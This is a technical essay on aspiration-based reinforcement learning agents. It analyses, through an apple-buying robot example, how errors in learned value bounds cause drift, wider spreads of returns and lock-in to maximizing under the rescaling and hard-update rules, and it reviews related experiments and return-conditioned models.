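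An aspiration-based agent also takes actions that its reference policies would not, so calibrating their state values isn't enough. The residuals for the actions it takes, weighted by λ and 1 − λ, would need to average zero. One way to do this is to group the agent's logged transitions by aspiration and correct the bounds until δ averages zero in every group. The corrections change the agent's aspirations and perhaps the actions it chooses, so it would have to collect new episodes and repeat the procedure.

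Calibration does deal with the misleading vendors. Bags with an estimate of 5 contain four apples on average, so their corrected estimate is 4. To find a bag expected to contain five apples, the robot now has to look for a vendor whose original estimate was 7.

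## How wrong bounds widen the spread of returns and push the agent to extremes

Calibration and the drift formula both deal with averages. A household that wants five apples a day may be unhappy with a robot that brings ten on one day and none on the next, even though the average is right. Wrong bounds can widen the spread of returns in this way, and they can also turn an aspiration-based agent into a maximizer for the rest of an episode, sometimes without any drift.

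### Following a single shift

Suppose an earlier error has shifted the robot's aspiration by Δ, and all later bounds are exact. Rescaling multiplies this shift by factors that average 1, so the expected return also shifts by Δ. On any single path, the shift can grow or disappear.

Suppose the robot's bus journey to the market has five connections, each of which it makes with probability 2/3. If it misses one, it goes home with nothing. If it makes them all, it can buy any number of apples from zero to six. Each successful connection multiplies the shift by 3/2. The robot reaches the market with probability 0.13, and the shift is then 7.6 Δ. If it misses a connection, the shift is zero. If the household asks for 0.4 apples, the robot reaches the market with an aspiration of about 3.0. If an error raises the initial aspiration to 0.5, it arrives with 3.8.

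The average of the squared factor is 2/3 × 9/4 = 3/2 per connection, so the spread of the shift grows exponentially even though its mean stays the same. Its standard deviation is 2.6 Δ after five connections and 7.5 Δ after ten. Only steps with random outcomes cause this growth, because a step whose outcome is certain has a factor of 1. With exact bounds, an outcome of probability p has a factor of at most 1/p.

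With a discount factor γ, each step multiplies a shift by 1/γ on average, instead of by 1. For γ = 0.99, a shift is on average 2.7 times as large after a hundred steps. Discounting cancels this growth in the discounted return, but a household that counts apples without discounting them would notice it.

The robot stops passing the shift from step to step when it has to mix two clipped actions. In the original apple market, raising the aspiration from 3.75 to 4.25 increases the chance of buying two packs from 25% to 42%. The average rises by half an apple because more trips bring home six apples instead of three.

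The earlier example with the wrong upper bound for public transport shows how this affects the spread. The target is again 2.5 apples.

| Upper bound for public transport | Expected return | Chance of six apples | Standard deviation of the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4 | 67% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 33% | 2.4 |
| 4 (correct) | 2.5 | 17% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 11% | 1.9 |
| 8 | 2.17 | 6% | 1.7 |

Here a bound that is too low widens the spread and one that is too high narrows it.

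Errors can also widen the spread of returns without changing the mean. Suppose the bus goes to one of two markets with equal probability, and the robot can buy up to six apples at either. Its stored upper bounds are 7 for one market and 5 for the other, and its other estimates are correct. The errors average zero, so there is no residual. With a target of 3, the robot aims for 3.5 apples at one market and 2.5 at the other. If similar errors of half an apple occurred independently at each of a hundred steps, they would add about five apples to the standard deviation of the return. Unlike drift, this variation averages out over many episodes, so it matters most for tasks the agent does only once.

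### Narrow ranges

Suppose a neighbour's tree has ripe fruit one morning in ten, and the robot may then pick at most two apples. The expected number of apples from a visit ranges from 0 to 0.2. An aspiration of 0.1 is halfway along this range (λ = 1/2), so the robot aims for one apple if the fruit is ripe.

If the network estimates the upper bound for the visit as 0.3 instead of 0.2, λ falls to 1/3. The robot then aims for 0.67 apples at a ripe tree, a third of an apple less than with the correct bound, although its average return falls by only 0.033. If the estimate is 0.1 too low instead, λ is 1, so the robot picks two apples whenever it can and its average return is twice the target.

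A small error η in the upper bound changes λ by about −λη/W, where W is the width of the action's range. The same error in the lower bound changes λ by about −(1 − λ)η/W. An error that hardly changes λ when the range is ten apples wide can therefore move it from one end to the other when the range is a fifth of an apple wide.

Narrow ranges are common near the end of an episode, when there is little left to decide. They do little harm there because the next ranges are narrow too. They are riskier when an action usually settles the outcome but occasionally leads to a state with many options. Such states are also likely to be rare in the training data.

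A designer could make λ less sensitive to errors in the bounds by giving every estimated range a minimum width. If the robot widened each range around its midpoint to at least 0.5 apples, λ would be 0.4 instead of 1/3 for the bound that is too high, and 0.6 instead of 1 for the one that is too low. But this would make the robot less accurate when the bounds are right. With a target of 0.2, it would pick only 1.4 apples from a ripe tree on average, instead of the two it needs.

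### Bounds that cross

If two networks learn the bounds separately, nothing in their training keeps the lower bound below the upper. In the last step of an episode with fixed rewards, each action's true bounds are equal, so two networks with independent, symmetric errors would put them in the wrong order about half the time. The agent has no further aspiration to pass on then, so this causes only small errors in its mixing probabilities.

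Crossed bounds do more damage at the neighbour's tree. Suppose the robot's lower bound for the visit is 0.12 apples and its upper bound 0.08. Dumas defines clipping as two operations. The agent takes the larger of the aspiration and the lower bound, and then the smaller of that result and the upper bound. With these numbers the result is 0.08 for any aspiration, so

λ = (0.08 − 0.12) / (0.08 − 0.12) = 1

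and the robot picks as much as it can. If a programmer wrote the two operations in the opposite order, the result would always be 0.12, λ would be 0, and the robot would pick nothing. The two versions are equivalent as long as the bounds are in the right order, so a test with exact bounds would not reveal the difference.

A simple fix is to clip the aspiration to the interval between the two numbers, regardless of which is larger, and then apply the usual formula for λ. For an aspiration of 0.1, this gives λ = 1/2. The linear map of Dima and colleagues does the same thing, because it matches the values policy by policy, regardless of which is larger.

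This also helps when the values are exact, because the ranking of two moderate reference policies can reverse. For example, one policy might always buy three apples at the small market, while the other waits for the large market and buys six. The second policy has the higher value until the robot learns that the large market is closed.

Dumas's first rescaling agent could also leave the range because it calculated λ from the action value in its third network without clipping that value to the bounds. If the bounds for public transport are 2 and 4 but the third network gives 4.5, then λ is 1.25 and the aspiration at the market is 6.75, more than the robot can buy. If every action's value was below the aspiration, this agent took the action with the highest value, and if every value was above it, the action with the lowest. An inconsistency between networks could therefore lead directly to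 an extreme action. The later design avoids this because it has no third network.

Dumas also introduced a smoothing factor μ, which pulls each new λ towards the previous one to stop λ from swinging between very low and very high values. Smoothing may steady the training, but it adds another inconsistency, because his algorithm uses the smoothed λ only in the training target and the agent still acts on the unsmoothed one. If λ jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 and μ is 1/2, the network learns a value for λ = 0.5. When the next range is six apples wide, the aspiration in the training target is then 1.8 apples lower than the one the agent passes on.

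### Locked into maximizing

If the bounds are those of the maximizer and the minimizer, and the agent takes an action whose aspiration is at the upper end of its range, then λ is 1 and the next aspiration equals the next state's upper bound. Only an action with the highest upper bound can meet that aspiration, so the agent takes one, and λ is 1 again. The agent therefore maximizes until the episode ends. If λ is 0, it minimizes in the same way.

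The agent also stays locked in when the estimates are wrong, as long as it computes each state's upper bound as the largest upper bound of the actions there. Errors can push λ to 1, but later errors cannot bring it back. If an agent has a 1% chance of getting locked in at each step, independently of earlier steps, the chance that it is maximizing or minimizing after a hundred steps is 63%.

Being locked in is not always a fault. A robot with exact bounds that should buy five apples in ten days may buy one on each of the first five days and then minimize, because it has all it needs. It may also wait five days and then maximize. With exact bounds, the agent becomes locked in only when the target requires it or when neither candidate action's range contains the aspiration. The latter often happens late in a task, when few choices remain.

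Underestimated upper bounds make the agent start maximizing too early. Suppose a robot can buy zero or one apple a day for a hundred days and its target is 95, so it should be free to skip any five days. If the network's upper bounds on the first day are five apples too low, 95 looks like the most the robot can get. It then buys an apple every day and brings home a hundred. It overshoots the target by only about 5%, but it has maximized at every step.

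An agent can even behave in an extreme way in every episode and have no drift at all. Suppose a robot with a target of 3 apples can go to a small market, where it can buy zero to four, or to a large one, where it has to buy at least two and can buy up to eight. Both ranges contain 3, so with exact bounds it can go to either and buy three apples. Now suppose that at home it underestimates the upper bound for the small market as 2.5 and overestimates the lower bound for the large one as 3.5. Neither range seems to contain 3, so the robot tosses a coin:

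- At the small market, it arrives with λ = 1 and buys all four apples.
- At the large market, it arrives with λ = 0 and buys two, the least it can.

The average is exactly 3 because the two errors cancel. But the robot now randomizes between maximizing and minimizing, an approach that would be disastrous for the climate. Deliberately cautious bounds also make the ranges too narrow.

The designers would consider this behaviour a failure even if the average return were exactly right. The main working hypothesis in SatisfIA's *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* is that an artificial general intelligence must not aim to maximize any function of the state or history of the world, and the expected return is such a function. The project also wants people to write the decision rule by hand instead of letting it emerge from training, so that its properties are known in advance. With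 learned bounds the rule is still written by hand, but errors in the network can determine whether it maximizes. A locked-in agent also has almost no freedom to choose actions by safety criteria.

A designer might try to prevent this by preferring actions that keep the aspiration near the middle of the range. The SatisfIA team tested this on an example in which an agent can harvest or eat up to six apples a day and should have fourteen more after a week. At the start, λ would be 0.69 if the agent did nothing that day and 0.61 if it harvested six apples. The criterion therefore picks the largest harvest on the first two days, then two apples on the third and none after that. λ stays away from the ends of the range, but only because the agent takes extreme actions early. The criterion also depends on the estimated range, so it may not detect when a wrong bound has distorted λ.

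### Moderate reference policies

Another remedy is to use the values of two moderate policies as bounds. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* calls these values "safety bounds". They cause no drift if the agent knows them exactly, and they change what happens at λ = 1.

Suppose the ten-day robot's reference policies buy an apple each day with probability 0.2 and 0.8, so its range on the first day is 2 to 8. If an error pushes λ to 1 and the later bounds are exact, the robot averages about eight apples instead of ten. It can also move away from the top of the range. With an aspiration of 8 and ten days left, it has to buy an apple, which lowers its aspiration to 7, just below the next day's upper bound of 7.2. After buying on the first four days, it may skip the fifth.

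The drawback is that the robot must refuse targets below 2 or above 8. In tasks where each action affects what is possible later, much more of the range can be lost. Dumas proposed learning the bounds from two agents with fixed relative aspirations. In his small test case with an expected return of 20λ², aspirations of 0.2 and 0.8 give a range of 0.8 to 12.8, although the true range is 0 to 20. If any reward requires ten correct actions in a row, the upper agent succeeds with probability 0.8¹⁰, so the highest target is only 11% of the maximum.

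Moderate bounds also make some errors more likely to matter. The ten-day robot's range is now six apples wide instead of ten, so an error of a given size moves λ 1.7 times as far. The ranges of its actions are also narrower and more often fail to contain the aspiration. The agent may therefore reach the end of its range more often, but it does less harm there. This protection depends on the estimates for later states. If the robot badly overestimates what the upper reference policy will achieve from tomorrow on, it may go back to buying an apple every day.

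### Target intervals

The household can give the robot an interval of acceptable expected returns instead of a single number. SatisfIA's project text explains that policies with exactly the right expected return form a set with one dimension fewer than the set of all policies, so it has zero volume. Policies whose expected return falls within an interval form a set with positive volume. An agent with slightly wrong bounds will almost always miss an exact target, but its expected return may still fall within the interval.

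Using intervals also makes the agent less likely to get locked in. In the two-market example, suppose the bounds are wrong as before but the target is 2.5 to 3.5 apples. The estimated range for the small market ends at 2.5, so the robot shifts its interval down to 1.5 to 2.5. The midpoint of 2 gives λ = 0.8 instead of 1. On arrival, the robot rescales the midpoint to 3.2 apples and keeps the interval's width, so the interval runs from 2.7 to 3.7. At the large market, the same procedure gives an interval from about 2.2 to 3.2. Both intervals contain 3, so the robot can buy exactly three apples at either market.

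An interval helps little if it is narrow compared with the error. If the household accepts only 2.9 to 3.1 apples, the robot aims for about 3.8 at the small market and 2.1 at the large one, which is almost as extreme as when the target is a single number.

Intervals also help when the estimated range is narrow. Suppose the robot at the neighbour's tree has an aspiration of −0.1 to 0.3 apples. This is wider than the estimated range for the visit, so the robot shrinks it to match that range. The midpoint then has λ = 1/2 whether the estimated upper bound is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and the robot aims for about one apple if the fruit is ripe.

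In Dima and colleagues' method, an interval that has shrunk to fit a range never widens again. If the robot takes public transport with a target of 2.25 to 2.75 apples, it arrives at the market with an interval from 3.5 to 4. If it arrives too late, the range is the single point 0, and the interval shrinks to that point. The average over both outcomes runs from 2.33 to 2.67, within the original interval. The guarantee holds even if the interval shrinks to a point, but from then on the robot is as sensitive to errors as it would be with a single-number target.

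The agent can also shrink the interval on purpose. Smaller action intervals are easier to combine into an acceptable mixture, so the agent can give more probability to the action it chose freely, but it has less choice later. Dima and colleagues suggest multiplying the width by at most 1 − 1/T at each step, where T is the number of steps left. With this limit, an interval two apples wide with ten days left shrinks to at most 1.8 apples after the first day and 1.6 after the second, and ends as a point. If the bounds may be wrong, the agent might do better to keep the interval wide for longer.

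Another method rescales each end of the interval separately. For public transport, the ends are at λ = 1/8 and λ = 3/8, so the interval at the market runs from about 3.4 to 4.1. The average of the intervals over both outcomes is then the original interval, and a lucky outcome can widen it. An interval that reaches the upper bound continues to reach it, so the agent can maximize at every later step but does not have to. A satisficer therefore remains a satisficer, which the shrinking method does not guarantee.

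Neither method removes drift, so the expected return may end up as much as T ε outside the interval, where ε is the largest residual. If the household knows a limit on the residuals, it can ask for a narrower interval than the one it accepts. For a ten-day task with residuals of at most 0.05 apples, the drift is at most 0.5 apples, so a household that accepts four to six apples should ask for 4.5 to 5.5.

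## Correcting the target by the rewards already received

A robot that should bring home five apples and has three in its basket still needs two, whatever its network predicts about the days ahead. Rescaling never uses this number. The hard update relies on it, by subtracting the reward r from the current aspiration e and, if the agent discounts future rewards, dividing the rest by γ:

e′ = (e − r) / γ

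Without discounting, the reward received so far plus the remaining aspiration equals the initial target after every step, on every path. Under rescaling, only the average of this sum stays constant, and only if the bounds are consistent. But a rescaling agent finishes with an aspiration of zero, while a hard-updating agent may finish with part of its target left over:

return = initial target − aspiration left over at the end

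The drift is therefore the average leftover with its sign reversed. With discounting, a leftover after T steps is multiplied by γ^T. The network's estimates don't appear in this equation. They matter only because the agent uses them to choose actions, and a bad choice can make the remainder unreachable. As long as the agent can still reach the remainder and judges its last decisions correctly, earlier errors do no harm.

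The hard update also removes the effect of luck on the return. Suppose the ten-day robot has a target of six apples, and on the first day a neighbour gives it two apples or none with equal probability. A rescaling robot ends up with seven apples if it gets the gift and five if it doesn't. A hard-updating robot that also buys an apple on the first day then needs three more with the gift or five more without it. It can get either number in the remaining nine days, so it always ends up with six.

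### When the remainder is out of reach

Dumas gives a counterexample in which the agent knows all the rewards in advance. Its target is 10, without discounting, and its first action leads to one of two states. In one state it has already received 15, so its new aspiration is −5. No action can meet this aspiration, and the episode ends with a return of 15. In the other state it has received 1, so it needs 9 more, and it picks an action that gives a reward of exactly 9. The returns of 15 and 10 average 12.5.

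To average 10, the agent would have to finish the second branch with a return of only 5. The hard update doesn't make it do so, because its aspiration in one branch doesn't depend on what would have happened in the other.

The same fault can make an agent fall short of its target. A hard-updating robot gets no apples from the trip to the market by public transport, so it arrives with its target of 2.5 unchanged. As in the first section, it then averages only two apples, even though all its bounds are correct.

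Discounting adds to the problem because dividing by γ makes the unmet part of the target grow at every step, possibly beyond any return the agent can still collect.

### The same errors under both rules

The next table applies both rules to wrong bounds, most of them from earlier examples. The ten-day robot has a target of 5 apples, and the robot on public transport has a target of 2.5.

| Task and error | Rescaling | Hard update |
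|---|---|---|
| Ten days, upper bounds gain an error of 0.1 per day, early buyer | 4.70 | 5 |
| The same, late buyer | 4.35 | 5 |
| Ten days, upper bounds gain an error of 0.3 per day, late buyer | 3 | 4 |
| Ten days, training stopped after five rounds | 10 | 5 |
| Ten days, every bound one apple too high | 4 | 4 |
| Public transport, upper bound of 3 instead of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Public transport, correct bounds | 2.5 | 2 |

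With an error of 0.1 per day, the hard update brings both buyers exactly to the target. With an error of 0.3 per day, the late buyer waits too long. When it still needs five apples and has five days left, it estimates that it can skip one more day and still get up to 5.5. Once it skips that day, it can get only four, and no later correction to the target can recover the missing apple.

If training stopped after five rounds, both robots buy an apple on the first day. The hard-updating robot then needs only four more and stops when it has them.

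The constant offset leaves the agent with one apple fewer under either rule, because it takes effect on the last day, when no steps remain to correct it. So the hard update still depends on correct estimates for the final decisions. On public transport, the wrong bound doesn't affect the hard-updating robot, but the robot still misses the target because of luck.

### Which tasks suit which rule

Rescaling keeps every aspiration within the estimated range but requires consistent bounds. The hard update tolerates many wrong bounds, but it is biased wherever chance or an irreversible step makes the remaining target unattainable.

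The hard update therefore suits tasks with many small decisions and little randomness, in which the agent can keep collecting rewards, or stop, until near the end. Stopping is especially useful for an agent whose values are still too low, because such an agent tends to collect too much at first. Rescaling suits tasks in which a few large random events decide the outcome, provided a planner can compute the bounds from a good model. The choice also depends on what the user wants. If the agent does a task only once, the user may accept a small bias in the average return to get a return that is usually close to the target.

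A household can also combine the rules. The weekly shopping plan from the first section, which tops up a reserve of five apples, is a hard update from one week to the next. If a rescaling robot brings home one apple too few on every trip, the reserve settles at four apples, and the shortfall doesn't accumulate.

### Between the two rules

Dumas also blended the rules within an episode. Let ê be the aspiration that rescaling would pass on, and Q(s, a) the estimated value of the chosen action. With a parameter ρ between 0 and 1, the next aspiration is

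e′ = e/γ − (1 − ρ) × r/γ + ρ × (ê − Q(s, a)/γ)

For ρ = 0 this is the hard update. For ρ = 1 it becomes

e′ = ê + (e − Q(s, a))/γ

This modifies rescaling by adding the gap between the agent's target e and the return it expects from its action. If the agent mixes two actions whose values average e, the gaps average to zero, so Dumas describes ρ = 1 as equivalent to rescaling in expectation.

The correction matters when every action's estimated value is below the target. Suppose a robot has a target of five apples, but its best action has an estimated value of only three, one now and two later. Ordinary rescaling would pass on a target of two, which drops the two-apple shortfall. The modified rule passes on four, which is five minus the one already received, so the robot can still reach five if the estimate was too low.

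Dumas introduced this correction because his agent was too pessimistic in a bandit task, which offers the same choice of options in every round. As a side effect, the gap is large early in training, when all values are small, so the agent picks the highest-valued actions at the start of each episode.

The effect of ρ on the drift follows from the running sum of rewards received and remaining aspiration. Without discounting, and with Q(s, a) equal to the action's own aspiration e_a, each step changes this sum by ρ times the amount by which rescaling would change it. Therefore

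drift = ρ × E[ sum over all steps of (1 − λ) b− + λ b+ ] − E[ aspiration left over at the end ]

A smaller ρ reduces the effect of inconsistent bounds but makes leftovers more likely. On public transport with correct bounds and a target of 2.5, the robot averages 2 apples for ρ = 0, 2.08 for ρ = 1/2 and 2.5 for ρ = 1. With the upper bound at 3 instead of 4, the averages for the same values of ρ are 2, 2.33 and 3. In that case ρ = 0.625 would hit the target exactly, but only because the effects of the inconsistent bounds and the leftovers happen to cancel. In Dumas's tests, small values of ρ worked best.

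### Models that count down a requested return

Many more papers use the hard update without calling it that. The Decision Transformer (Chen et al., 2021) is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, that learns from recorded episodes. It learns to predict each action from the recent states and actions and from the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards still to come in that episode.

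Future rewards are unknown when the model acts, so the user supplies a target return instead. The model predicts an action, the agent carries it out, and the program subtracts the reward from the target before the next prediction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this subtraction as the model's closed-loop control mechanism. The transformer may not be essential, since according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, a small ordinary network trained the same way matches it on most tasks in a standard simulated-robot benchmark.

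Unlike an aspiration-based agent, such a model has no bounds and doesn't check whether the remainder is feasible. If the request is too high, the model has to act on an input unlike anything in its data. If it is too low, the model may imitate mediocre episodes.

The achieved return often misses the requested one by a wide margin. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested six such models on nine datasets from simulated robots that hop, walk or run. They requested returns across the benchmark's whole range, ran 30 episodes for each request, and measured the root mean square gap between requested and achieved scores, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The gap averaged 21.4 points for the Decision Transformer. On the running robot, the achieved return hardly changed with the request.

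Some of this gap may come from requests for returns that the data hardly cover. Across the individual datasets, the Decision Transformer's gap averages 25 points for data from a mediocre policy and 19 points when the data also include expert episodes.

*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) had already reported that the original model could not match its return to the target, and proposed a different architecture to reduce the absolute error. In Yang and Zhang's comparison, this architecture has a gap of 18.6 points. Two models that also learn to prefer actions with high estimated values do worse than the original, with gaps of 33 and 34 points, because they favour these actions whatever return the user requests.

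Yang and Zhang's own method reduces the average gap to 9 points. It also learns a value function, but uses it only for comparisons. During training, it raises or lowers the requested return and penalizes the model if the estimated value of its action moves in the opposite direction. The size of the estimates doesn't affect whether a penalty applies, so the method depends less on exact values than rescaling does. It still doesn't guarantee that the agent will achieve the requested return.

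The theoretical bounds are also looser than those for rescaling. Yang and Zhang quote a 2022 bound on how far the achieved return falls below the requested return. This bound grows with the square of the number of steps and shrinks with the fourth root of the number of training samples, so a task twice as long needs 256 times as much data to keep the same bound. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the gap between the achieved and requested returns into two parts. One is random with mean zero and shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. The other is a bias that more data alone does not remove, and most of its terms also grow with the square of the number of steps.

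### Why chance misleads these models

A recorded episode may have reached its return through luck, and a model that imitates the episode takes the same gamble. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) illustrates this with a choice between one action that always gives a reward of 1 and two gambles. Return-conditioned models fail at this task even with infinite data.

An example shows how the error arises. Suppose one stall sells bags of exactly three apples, and another sells bags that contain three apples or none with equal probability. If a robot's recorded purchases were split equally between the stalls, two thirds of the purchases that yielded three apples came from the reliable stall and one third from the unreliable one. When asked for three apples, a model that has learned these proportions perfectly chooses the unreliable stall a third of the time. It averages 2.5 apples, although it could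 have had three every time. If only 1% of the recorded purchases came from the reliable stall, it averages about 1.5.

An aspiration-based agent with correct values avoids this mistake because it estimates the unreliable bag's expected value as 1.5 apples. The return-to-go mixes the effect of the action with the effect of chance, whereas an expected value averages over the chance outcomes. *You Can't Count on Luck* concludes that conditioning can reliably achieve only goals that don't depend on the environment's randomness. According to the survey, when the requested return is high, the model chooses actions with a high best case instead of a high average.

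Subtracting the rewards received from the target can repair some of the damage. If the model gets an empty bag, its target is still three apples, so it may try again if the task allows another purchase and the records contain similar situations.

### Penalizing the distance from the target

An agent can also take unreachable remainders into account before it acts. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a number called the stock to the description of each state. The stock c starts at minus the target and changes by the rule

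c′ = (c + r) / γ

so it is the aspiration of the hard update with the opposite sign. The agent estimates the whole distribution of the future return G, not only its mean. It then chooses the action with the smallest expected distance |c + G|, or the smallest expected square (c + G)².

Minimizing the expected squared distance to the target is a different goal from matching the target on average. The expected squared distance equals the square of the drift plus the variance of the return, so the agent accepts some drift if this reduces the variance enough. In the apple market with a target of 2.5, it would walk and buy one pack every time, because three apples is half an apple from the target. A rescaling robot on public transport averages exactly 2.5, but its returns have a standard deviation of 2.1. In Dumas's counterexample, an agent that penalizes distance would also finish the second branch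 at 10, so it would also average 12.5 if it took the same first action.

Ávila Pires and colleagues prove guarantees for planning with such penalties. If the task has a fixed maximum number of steps, their version of value iteration finds an optimal policy after that many rounds. If the task has no such limit but γ is below 1, the policy's distance from the optimum after n rounds shrinks in proportion to γ^n, and one term of the bound includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

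The second guarantee requires a Lipschitz penalty, meaning that a change in the return changes the penalty by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The absolute distance meets this condition, but the squared distance does not. Both guarantees concern the expected penalty, not the drift. They also assume exact updates, so they don't account for the errors of a learned network.

Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a deep Q-network that takes the stock as an extra input. They first tested it on a 16-cell grid without randomness, where the agent could collect rewards of 2 in one corner and −1 in another. Over 30 training runs, requests for returns of 7, 5, 3 and 1 produced averages of 6.95, 4.98, 3.00 and 1.01. The largest miss was for −2, where the average was −1.85. When they requested returns that an agent had already produced, it repeated them to within about 0.03. They conclude that the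 original misses probably came from function approximation and from discounting, which makes many exact returns unattainable.

They also used the video game Pong, where the agent had to win or lose points on purpose.

| Requested return | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 2.26 | 1.90 | 0.88 | −0.23 | −1.03 | −2.06 | −3.97 |

The agent came close to its target except when it had to win by 4, probably because the training data contained too few useful examples of that. The episodes were shortened to 25 seconds because, with γ = 0.997 and 15 actions per second, a point scored after that would count for less than a third of one scored at the start.

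The Pong results depended on relabeling recorded steps during training as if the episode had started with a different target. The program can do this because simple arithmetic gives the stock from the rewards. One episode then provides practice for many targets. A hard-updating agent could also train this way.

Wrong estimates can still shift the return. In another grid, the agent had to collect at least a given amount in as few steps as possible, and the penalty for each unit of shortfall was equivalent to 50 steps. With minimums of 1, 2 and 3, it collected 1.41, 2.47 and 3.62 on average. Raising the penalty to 500 steps should hardly affect an agent with accurate estimates, but the averages rose to 3.38, 4.75 and 5.83. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that the agent slightly misjudged the risk of a shortfall and that the high penalty magnified this error.

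## What experiments with learned bounds found

Dumas tested rescaling and the hard update with neural networks during his 2023 internship. His tests still appear to be the only published ones in which an agent rescales its target between bounds it has learned. *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning* records that he also released the code, which builds on Stable Baselines3, an open-source library of reinforcement learning algorithms.

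### Three small tasks

In the repeated bandit, the agent picks one of several options, or arms, in each of a fixed number of rounds. Each arm's reward is that arm's average plus normally distributed noise. The network's only input is the number of rounds that have passed.

The boat race takes place on a small grid. The agent gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and loses 1 point for any other move. One way to maximize its score is to keep circling the course.

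In the empty grid, the agent can turn left, turn right or step forward, and has to find a goal square in the bottom right corner. It gets no reward until it arrives, and then receives

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit)

If it runs out of time, it gets nothing. This task is harder to learn because the only reward comes at the end.

Dumas scaled the rewards so that the best policy has a return of 1 in every task. Unless he states otherwise, his plots show the average return over ten training runs, with 100 test episodes per run. This average can hide drift in individual agents. If the ten agents' drifts are independent, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the plotted average is typically off by only about 0.03, roughly a third as much as a typical agent.

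He first measured the returns of agents that keep λ fixed. In the repeated bandit, the return rose linearly with λ, as theory predicts for tasks where actions affect only the rewards. An agent could therefore hit any target in the bandit by choosing λ once, without passing a target from round to round. In the boat race, the return seemed to grow with the square of λ. The results for the empty grid looked similar but were noisy, and the return dropped at λ = 1, where the agent should have done best. He took this drop as a sign that the deep Q-network itself was unstable in this task, but he had no time to tune its settings.

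### Three networks trained together

In AR-DQN (aspiration rescaling DQN), the early design, two networks estimate the bounds and a third estimates the agent's own action values.

Dumas found that AR-DQN was more stable with the hard update than with rescaling. He attributes the instability with rescaling to the start of training, when inaccurate values led to inaccurate rescaling and poor actions. A deep Q-network tries many random actions at first, then gradually fewer. By the time the agent had settled on a policy that missed its target on average, it was exploring too little to find a better one.

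In the repeated bandit, the agent's values were too low, so it was too pessimistic about which targets it could reach. The update rule suggests one reason why more training might not fix this. The third network learns from the reward plus the aspiration that the agent passes on. But that aspiration depends on λ, the position of the network's own estimate Q(s, a) between the two bounds. If both bounds match the rewards and values that follow them, and there is no smoothing or discounting, the training target averages

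(1 − λ) Q−(s, a) + λ Q+(s, a) = Q(s, a)

for any value of Q(s, a) between the bounds. The estimate confirms itself, and training gives the network no reason to move it. Only the last step is different, because the reward there fixes the value.

Suppose the ten-day robot has learned the last day correctly, but on every earlier day the third network's estimates lie a quarter of the way up from the lower bound to the upper. On the first day, it then values buying an apple at 3.25 and buying nothing at 2.25. If the household asks for five apples, the robot buys one that day because buying has the higher value. It then buys an apple with probability 1/4 on each of the other nine days, so it brings home 3.25 apples on average, as it estimated, although it could have brought home ten.

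Dumas dealt with the pessimism by letting the agent carry forward the gap between its target and the estimated value of its action, as described in the previous section. In the bandit, training went through the same phases for every target. At first the agent chose the best arm at the start of each episode, so it far overshot its target. Later it learned to avoid rewards towards the end of the episode, and its average return fell until it was close to the target.

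This agent reached roughly the right average by maximizing first and holding back later. SatisfIA is meant to avoid such extreme actions, and a plot of average returns can't show whether an agent takes them.

### Mixing the two rules

Dumas then varied ρ, which blends the hard update (ρ = 0) with rescaling (ρ = 1), and the smoothing parameter μ. For each pair of values, he trained AR-DQN on ten different targets and calculated the root mean square gap between the average return and the target. Good results required a small ρ, while the effect of μ was harder to predict. He concluded that rescaling needed further refinement.

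For comparison, suppose the ten targets are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. An agent that ignored them and always got half of the maximum would have an error of 0.32, and a maximizer would have 0.59. An error of 0.1 could mean that the agent missed every target by 0.1, or missed one by 0.32 and hit the other nine exactly.

Squaring also discards the direction of each miss. The direction would have helped identify the cause, since shrunken values and overly wide ranges produce different patterns of overshoot and shortfall.

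### Two bounds learned separately

LRAR-DQN, the later design, takes its bounds from two agents with fixed relative aspirations, so the same two networks can work for a series of targets.

After 100,000 training steps in the repeated bandit and the boat race, both reference agents had settled on their final policies, but the networks still underestimated the values. Rescaling did worse than the hard update at this stage. After 1 million steps, the hard update's results had not changed, and rescaling matched them.

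This comparison is the best available evidence that rescaling is sensitive to errors in the values. The reference policies had already converged, so better policies can't explain the improvement. The hard update is a control because it uses the same networks but depends less on exact values. The control is imperfect because an agent that is already close to its targets has little room to improve.

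In the bandit, an agent can learn the right policy long before its value estimates are accurate. Suppose there are ten rounds and two arms, which pay 0.1 and 0 on average. In the first round, a maximizer's true values for the arms are 1 and 0.9. A network whose estimates so far cover only five rounds of reward puts them at 0.5 and 0.4. The difference between the arms is correct, so the agent chooses the right one, but both estimates are about half the true values. The robot whose training stopped after five rounds of value iteration also had the right policy before its values were accurate, and it overshot its target under rescaling but not under the hard update.

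Dumas concluded that rescaling needs precise values. His results also fit the weaker condition from the drift formula, which requires only that the bounds be consistent from step to step. Longer training probably reduced both the bound errors and the residuals, so the comparison can't separate their effects. He monitored the training loss and the average return, but not the residuals. Logging δ, the reward plus the next aspiration minus the current action's aspiration, would have shown how much of each miss came from inconsistent bounds.

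Some misses may also have had causes other than drift. The two reference agents support only part of the range of targets, and the agent clips any target outside that part before its first move, even if it knows all the values exactly. Any test of drift should exclude these targets or count them separately.

### The empty grid

LRAR-DQN did poorly on the empty grid. Dumas's untested explanation is that the method's two reference agents visited different states in training.

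The instability he noticed with fixed λ could be another cause. If a deep Q-network can't reliably learn to maximize in this grid, the network for the upper bound may be unreliable too, even in states it has often seen.

The observation may also lack information needed to estimate the bounds. The reward depends on the number of steps taken, but the observation, as Dumas describes it, contains only the tiles. An agent one step from the goal will receive about 0.91 if it has used 10% of its time and about 0.19 if it has used 90%. The network gets the same grid as input in both cases, so it can't estimate both values correctly.

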